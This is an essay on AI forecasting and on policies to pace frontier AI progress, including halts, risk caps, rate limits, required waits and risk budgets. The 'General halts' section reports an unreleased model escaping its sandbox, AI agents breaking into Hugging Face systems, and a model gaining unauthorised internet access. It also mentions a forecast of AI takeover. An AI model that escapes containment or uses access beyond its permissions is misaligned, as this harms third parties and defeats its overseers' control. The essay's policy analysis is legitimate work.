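Yudkowsky also argues that even experts often fail to see a breakthrough coming. In 1901, Wilbur Wright told his brother that powered flight was fifty years away, and they flew two years later. In 1939, Enrico Fermi was 90% confident that a chain reaction in uranium was impossible, and three years later he oversaw one. These cases show that an expert's confidence that a breakthrough is far off is weak evidence that it is, but Yudkowsky chose them because the experts were too pessimistic. Forecasters can also expect a breakthrough too early. Kokotajlo's median for AI that could replace almost all remote workers was once 2027, and he later pushed it back.

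Events since 2017 have mostly supported the claim about alarms. Yudkowsky predicted that, close to the end, sceptics would still point out that no AI could hold a truly sensible conversation or write computer science papers. AI can now hold such a conversation, but people still dispute whether it can write the papers and how near the danger is. When the heads of several AI companies called for a slowdown in 2026, some critics saw the call as a distraction from present harms.

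But action doesn't require everyone to agree. A democratic government can pass a law with a majority, and the evidence may persuade a majority without persuading every expert. Ord expects the danger to become easier to see if progress is gradual, because people will be able to observe what existing systems do instead of extrapolating. Yudkowsky might answer that the danger will become clear too late for any response that takes years to arrange.

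Debating when dangerous AI will arrive can help people delay. Yudkowsky noticed that donors who planned to give "next year" were often planning the same thing a year later. But admitting that nobody knows the date can also help people delay, and ending the debate about timelines wouldn't stop that. Ord compares a government that carries on as usual for that reason to a mayor who hears that a nearby volcano has a 20% chance of erupting next year and assumes it won't.

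### Which decisions depend on the date

Slow, fairly cheap preparation is worth starting under any of these forecasts. Governments can, for example, draft laws, train inspectors and study how to verify an agreement. Ord puts the chance of transformative AI within five years at about 1 in 5, so a project that takes five years to produce results keeps roughly 80% of its expected value. A forecaster who thought the chance was 90% should drop many such projects, but would have even more reason to hurry with the urgent ones.

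The date when AI becomes dangerous matters more if a halt would mean giving up a lot. People who think the next step is too risky, or that they are quickly losing the ability to stop, can decide without a forecast. Everyone else has to weigh the benefits of a few more steps against the chance of stopping too late. If the halt can only be short, they also have to time it more precisely.

People also need some view of when dangerous AI will arrive when they choose what to work on. One reply to Forethought's essay argues that most people should concentrate on the possibility that AI arrives soon, because that would be riskier and is easier to plan for. Ord would rather have different people prepare for different dates. That seems sensible for a large community, but a person with one career still has to choose which date to prepare for.

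A government can avoid some of the difficulty of predicting the year by passing a law well in advance and tying its start to something measurable, such as how much AI research AI systems can do unaided. But it needs a measure that companies can't easily dispute, and Anthropic's trouble with its own thresholds suggests that one will be hard to find.

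## Slowing, stopping or limiting the rate of progress

A regulator that judges each new model separately can approve a long series of small increases in risk without ever deciding whether the total is acceptable. A rule for the whole series has to either measure something that adds up from one model to the next or slow the pace of new models. Governments could use four kinds of rule, which treat small steps differently.

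| Rule | What it measures | What triggers it | Effect on many small steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| General halt | Whether development continues | A date or an event | Stops them all, if it covers small improvements |
| Cap on total risk | The risk from all systems together | An estimate that reaches the cap | Allows them until the total reaches the cap |
| Limit on the rate of increase | The rise in risk or capability over a period | A rise faster than the limit | Adds them up over the period, but lets the total keep growing |
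| Required wait | Time since a model finished training | A model much stronger than earlier ones | Delays each one, unless it is too small to count |

Much of the recent interest in such rules comes from people who build AI. On 28 July 2026, employees of the leading companies published an open letter called "Pacing the Frontier". When the programmer and blogger Willison wrote about it, 1,324 people had signed, including Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. The letter states that the world "lacks the technical and governance tools to deliberately pace frontier-wide progress" (Fortune, 2026). It asks the US government to support an international effort to develop these tools. Mowshowitz points out in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* that the signatories wanted the means to slow progress but didn't ask anyone to use them yet.

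### General halts

OpenAI has stopped some of its own work twice. *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reports that the two-week pause in training OpenAI disclosed in August came after an unreleased model escaped its sandbox. OpenAI said it was slowing down because its AI agents had broken into systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and because early evidence suggested that Astra might reach the "Critical" level for cybersecurity.

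From 20 September to 1 October, OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models because a research model had gained limited internet access. In November, the company said that frontier training now runs without live internet access and that a central system can stop a job's model output within 35 seconds of a halt order.

Both halts were short and dealt with particular security problems. A general halt would cover every developer and last until people had solved a much bigger problem. *Quickly, There's No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that Paul Christiano, a prominent alignment researcher, wants a pause until alignment and security are in a much better state. He thinks AI systems could take over within six to twelve months. A California bill, SB 11, would impose a moratorium.

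A halt that covered only large training runs would still allow risk creep, because companies could keep improving existing models with better tools or a little extra training. Twenty-four improvements of 3% each would double a model's ability, whatever measure is used.

*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". Amodei doesn't want authoritarian states to build powerful AI first, he expects great benefits from it, and he believes people can build it safely. He writes that Anthropic would stop developing it if the company no longer believed that. He also rejects the idea that AI carries a fixed chance of disaster, because developers can lower the risk by being careful. If he is right, the same step can be safer when people take it slowly.

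The mathematician Olle Häggström compares this to driving through thick fog near the Grand Canyon at 90 km/h and slowing to 50, even though the driver needs to stop. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (Häggström, 2026), he writes that 50 was too generous and 85 would have been more accurate.

Slowing down protects a driver if the car can then stop within the distance the driver can see. In Häggström's fog analogy, the driver can hardly see anything, so no speed is safe. Häggström and Amodei disagree partly about how much developers can learn about the next model before it becomes dangerous.

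### Caps and approvals

People who make the escalation argument worry about total risk, which a cap on total risk would limit directly. Nobody has agreed on a number for that cap, so recent proposals mostly limit capability instead. OpenAI's November proposal, for example, would limit how far AI may exceed human abilities. According to *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026), the limits would change as confidence in safety improves and as human capabilities grow. If people with AI assistants count as more capable, each new assistant could raise the limit for the next one. OpenAI could avoid this by comparing AI with what people can do without AI.

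Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would instead require the government to approve each advanced model before its release. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, write that the bill would in effect formalise the Trump administration's current approach. Earlier in 2026, Anthropic had to suspend two models for several weeks because of export controls. According to Fortune, OpenAI then had to delay the full rollout of GPT-5.6 after officials decided it had capabilities similar to those of Anthropic's models.

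Requiring approval for each model prevents risk creep only if officials use a fixed standard. An official who asks whether a model is much riskier than the last approved one could approve all five models in the earlier table of baselines, even though together they nearly triple the risk.

Representative Lori Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act is the least prescriptive of the three main federal bills. It sets no binding federal safety standards and relies on independent organisations to check models, though the government could still block dangerous ones. It also adds a category of catastrophic risk from recursive self-improvement, in which AI trains its own more powerful successors (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026, *Policy can still work on short timelines*). The bill therefore covers a danger that comes from a series of models, but it doesn't directly limit how quickly one model may follow another.

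### Limits on the rate of increase

In spring 2026, Krueger had not seen anyone propose a limit on how fast a developer may raise the risk. By December, a federal draft and a California bill had proposed something similar, but both would limit capabilities or computing power instead of risk.

Representatives Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer published an outline of the SAFE AI Act, a draft federal bill, on 19 November and a discussion draft about two weeks later. The bill would let CAISI, the government's centre for AI standards, require companies to specify and obey "bounds on the rate of growth in capabilities" or on what goes into developing a model. CAISI could also require a specified level of human oversight. Hashim and colleagues think this would in effect allow CAISI to ban fully automated AI research.

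The draft gives CAISI a power but doesn't define what rate of progress is too fast. METR estimates that time horizons double every 3.6 months. If that continued, they would grow from 27 hours to 2,000 hours, about a working year, in 22 months. If the law allowed only one doubling a year, the same growth would take just over six years. This limit would give society much longer to prepare for a 2,000-hour model, but it wouldn't prevent one from being developed.

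Most of the act would not apply for 18 months, although the Commerce Secretary could issue emergency halting orders almost immediately. At METR's rate, time horizons would grow 32-fold in those 18 months.

In California, state senator Josh Becker introduced SB 27, the Keeping Human Control of AI Act, on 7 December. According to *RTFB* (Mowshowitz, 2026), the bill would limit the computing power that companies use for AI research, set minimum spending on safety and security, and make companies wait before using new models for research. It could also lead to speed limits and even absolute limits on capability. Mowshowitz supports the bill, but says he would not have supported one like it a year earlier because he would have worried about poor or overly aggressive implementation.

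Regulators can measure computing power more easily than risk, but companies keep finding ways to get more from the same chips. If a law froze a company's computing power, better methods could still double what the company can do with it each year. If the law instead limited research to a share of the company's computing power, the company could also raise its limit by buying more chips. Regulators would have to tighten either limit over time to keep progress steady.

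None of these bills is law. The SAFE AI Act has one Republican backer, Maloy, and the new Congress begins on 3 January. White reports in *California state lawmakers introduce 2027 AI safety bills* that California's lawmakers start work in earnest on 4 January. None of the three federal bills would override stronger state laws, but another federal draft, the Great American AI Act, would block for three years any state laws on developing AI models, according to Newsweek's *California Unveils AI Bills as States Tighten Rules*.

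### Required waits

In his November plan, Amodei proposes that companies wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. The wait is meant to keep AI from speeding up its own development too quickly, and it gives people time to test the model. The plan also includes mandatory risk assessments, outside testing, evaluators inside companies and government power to block risky training.

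Anthropic has adopted a 14-day version as an experiment. It applies only to research aimed at making future models more capable, so staff can use the new model for other work straight away. Amodei says Anthropic may lengthen the wait over time. Anthropic has also delayed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks, to January, and will wait longer if its safeguards aren't ready, according to BNN Bloomberg's *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026).

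*A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) estimates the effect of these waits using the AI Futures Project's model of how AI speeds up AI research. In the model, a 60-day wait delayed superintelligence by 126 days and a 14-day wait delayed it by 37 days. Both delays are much shorter than the extra year or two that Amodei argued in September could greatly reduce the risk.

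A wait achieves little because researchers can keep using the previous model, which is only slightly worse. If models improve steadily at METR's doubling rate, a 14-day-old model has about 92% of the newest model's time horizon, and a 60-day-old model has about 68%. The AI Futures Project has suggested a stricter rule, under which only models trained at least nine months ago could help with AI research. A nine-month-old model would have about 18% of the newest model's time horizon.

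A company required to wait before using a much stronger model could avoid the wait by improving its models in small steps. *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing* (annawang, 2026) proposes to prevent this by comparing each version with the last model that completed a wait. Suppose a wait applies once a model is 10% more capable than that reference. A company that makes four successive improvements of 3% can use the first three versions immediately, but the fourth has to wait because it is about 12.6% more capable than the reference. If the company compared each version only with the one before, none would have to wait.

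Under this proposal, the wait would start at 10 days and might rise to 90, because more capable models may have problems that take longer to find. But a longer wait makes the world safer only if people use it to test and fix the model, or if the slower pace gives them time to prepare in other ways.

### A yearly budget of added risk

Krueger's idea was to limit risk itself. Suppose a regulator decides that all frontier AI together may add at most 0.4 in 1,000 to the yearly chance of catastrophe during 2027, compared with the models in use on 1 January. It gives each of four developers a budget of 0.08 in 1,000 and keeps the remaining 0.08 for newcomers and for mistakes. One developer's year might then look like this (all the numbers are invented):

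| Step | Added risk (per 1,000) | Left in the budget (per 1,000) |
|---|---|---|
| Staff start using a new model | 0.03 | 0.05 |
| The company releases it to the public | 0.02 | 0.03 |
| The company plans to release a stronger model | 0.05 | Over by 0.02 |
| It adds safeguards and releases the stronger model | 0.03 | 0 |

The company could also have waited until 2028 or bought part of another developer's budget, the way power companies trade pollution permits. It would therefore have a financial reason to improve its safeguards, which it lacks under a rule that only requires each model to be acceptable.

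A yearly limit on added risk doesn't by itself limit the total increase. If the regulator let the yearly risk rise by 0.4 in 1,000 every year, it would be 4 in 1,000 higher after a decade. If the regulator halved the permitted rise each year, the total increase would never exceed 0.8 in 1,000.

Any estimate of the added risk would be very uncertain. If experts thought a model added a risk of between 0.01 and 0.06 in 1,000, the regulator could count 0.06 against the company, which would give the company a reason to pay for better evidence. But the regulator would have to choose the experts, or the company would look for optimistic ones.

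Adding up each company's contribution could also miss most of the danger. In the earlier example, all three reckless developers would fit within a budget of 10 percentage points, although the total chance of catastrophe was 89.3%. The regulator would therefore have to estimate the total risk first and then decide how much of it to assign to each company.

Companies would also try to get around the budget by splitting steps. If the regulator ignored increases below 0.01 in 1,000, a company could split an increase of 0.05 in 1,000 into six equal parts and use none of its budget. The regulator could prevent this by comparing every model with the company's January model, because the second part would then count as an increase of about 0.017. Deducting a minimum amount from the budget for every step would also discourage splitting, but companies might then take one large step instead of several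 small ones, which people who make the reassurance argument would consider worse.

Companies could also get around the budget if they kept their strongest model in-house, as Anthropic has done with Model 2. A budget that covered only public releases would not count such a model, even if it helped to build every later one. The SAFE AI Act would address this by placing government evaluators inside companies to test models before staff use them. annawang proposes requiring companies to give an auditor a digital fingerprint of each version, so that they couldn't test one model and use another. Inspectors would still have to look for unregistered models and notice when a company gave an old model more freedom, which can increase the risk even if the model itself stays the same.

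### If rivals or other countries carry on

The most common objection to slowing down is that competitors won't. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) says AI leaders agree that progress may soon have to slow but believe that no single company can risk slowing down alone. In September, Altman raised the idea of a voluntary pause with rival companies, though Siddiqui notes in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* (2026) that agreement may be difficult. A law would solve much of this problem among American companies, because each would know that the others had to slow down too.

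It wouldn't bind China. If the United States leads by L months, slows to a fraction s of its normal speed and China continues at full speed, China catches up after L/(1 − s) months. By then the United States has made progress that would normally take sL/(1 − s) months. The slowdown has therefore given people

L/(1 − s) − sL/(1 − s) = L

extra months to prepare. A nine-month lead buys nine months, whether the United States stops completely or only slows down.

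An American slowdown gains more time if something slows China as well. If export controls on chips held China to three quarters of full speed, the United States could run at half speed for three years before China caught up, and people would gain 18 months. A complete halt would gain only 12 months, because China would catch up after a year. Slowing down can therefore gain more time than stopping, which supports Amodei's position as long as the controls work.

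Amodei thinks the United States has enough of an advantage to take reasonable precautions, and he wants to coordinate with China on safety. The two governments have agreed on a hotline for reporting AI incidents, which is a much smaller step than agreeing to slow down.

Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project doubts the American lead is nearly long enough. In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (Lifland, 2026), he argues that making the risk very small would take many years of slower development, so China would probably have to take part. He would pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to show China that the United States is serious, and then try very hard to negotiate. If China were determined to race anyway, he would resume as slowly as possible without losing.

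This plan is more cautious than Amodei's, but it risks more of the American lead. If negotiations took six months and failed, a nine-month lead could shrink to three. Lifland would probably consider the risk worthwhile because he doesn't think nine months would be enough to make superintelligence safe.

### Larger jumps and lost benefits

A pause might also make the next step larger. Researchers can keep finding better methods during the pause and companies can keep buying chips, and companies might use all of these at once when it ends. annawang would therefore restrict the use of new models inside a company and let training continue.

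Suppose that during a year-long pause, the number of chips doubles and better methods triple what each chip can do. The first model trained after the pause could then use six times the effective computing power of the last one trained before it. Without the pause, companies would have reached the same level a year earlier, but they would have learned something from the models in between.

A rate limit after the pause would restore those intermediate steps. If companies could increase effective computing power by at most 50% a quarter, they would need more than a year to use up the sixfold increase. A government could also limit new chips and some research during the pause, though it would be hard to stop researchers from coming up with new ideas.

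*Despite the risks, this is the best chance to jump* (wolajacy, 2026) objects that progress might not restart after a pause. It argues that AI has advanced quickly because of a huge wave of investment, which may not return once it stops. If AI could eventually save everyone from death, a pause that led to decades of slow progress would be a disaster for people alive today.

Investors have been less easily frightened so far. Amodei called for a slowdown in September, and when Anthropic sold shares to the public in November, the market valued it at $1.3 trillion. But nobody has tried a long halt, and investors who tolerate talk of a slowdown might not tolerate one that lasts years.

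Delay could harm many people even if investment did return. In his September essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), Amodei writes that his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later. He expects AI to cure most major diseases within five to ten years, yet he still wants to slow down. A slowdown would do less harm if the limits applied only to more capable models, because scientists and doctors could keep using existing ones. Someone who thinks the next model would save many lives and add almost no risk should still oppose the delay.

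### Measurement and the charge of regulatory capture

A cap or a budget requires an estimate of risk, which companies can't yet produce reliably. That is a good argument against writing a precise risk limit into law soon, but it applies less to the other rules. To enforce a wait, an auditor only has to decide which models it covers and check the dates. Enforcing a limit on computing power requires records of how companies use their chips. Nikola Jurkovic suggests in *Orienting to 1 year AGI timelines* (2026) that outside researchers should start measuring chip use now, along with how much AI research AI does, so that a pause would be possible if people wanted one.

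Regulators also have to decide what happens when nobody knows the risk. At present, a company can usually go ahead unless someone shows that its model is too dangerous. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published during the company's second halt, argues that developers should have to document their safety measures before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning (training by reward). OpenAI hopes these documents will eventually become full safety cases, which are structured arguments with evidence, as in aviation. If a regulator had to approve them, it could stop a company because its evidence was weak, without proving that its model was dangerous. This might prevent a disaster or hold up a harmless model for months.

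Axios' *AI leaders beg* (2026) reports that David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called Amodei's November plan "regulatory capture". He means that established companies would shape the rules to serve themselves. They can afford lawyers, auditors and safety teams more easily than small rivals can. A risk budget could make this worse if the regulator gave the largest shares to the largest companies, and auctioning the shares would favour the richest companies.

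The effect on competition between AI companies depends on the rule. A waiting period that applies only to frontier models slows the leader more than a company that is catching up. A limit on the whole frontier also gives smaller companies time to close the gap. A complete halt helps smaller companies less, because the leading companies could keep the best models until it ended.

Companies can also capture regulation by weakening it. In October, Politico published a draft federal bill that Anthropic had been circulating. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, argues that the bill was much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and might have made it harder to stop the release of a dangerous model. This supports Sacks's suspicion that companies want rules that suit them, but it suggests the answer may be to write stricter rules.

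Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Amodei's later plan would leave companies liable for harm they cause through carelessness, even if they followed the law, and would let states set stricter rules in most areas. A company that only wanted protection from competitors would be unlikely to ask for these provisions. Congress could further reduce the risk of regulatory capture by exempting small developers whose models are well behind the frontier, and by keeping company representatives out of decisions about how fast the frontier may advance.
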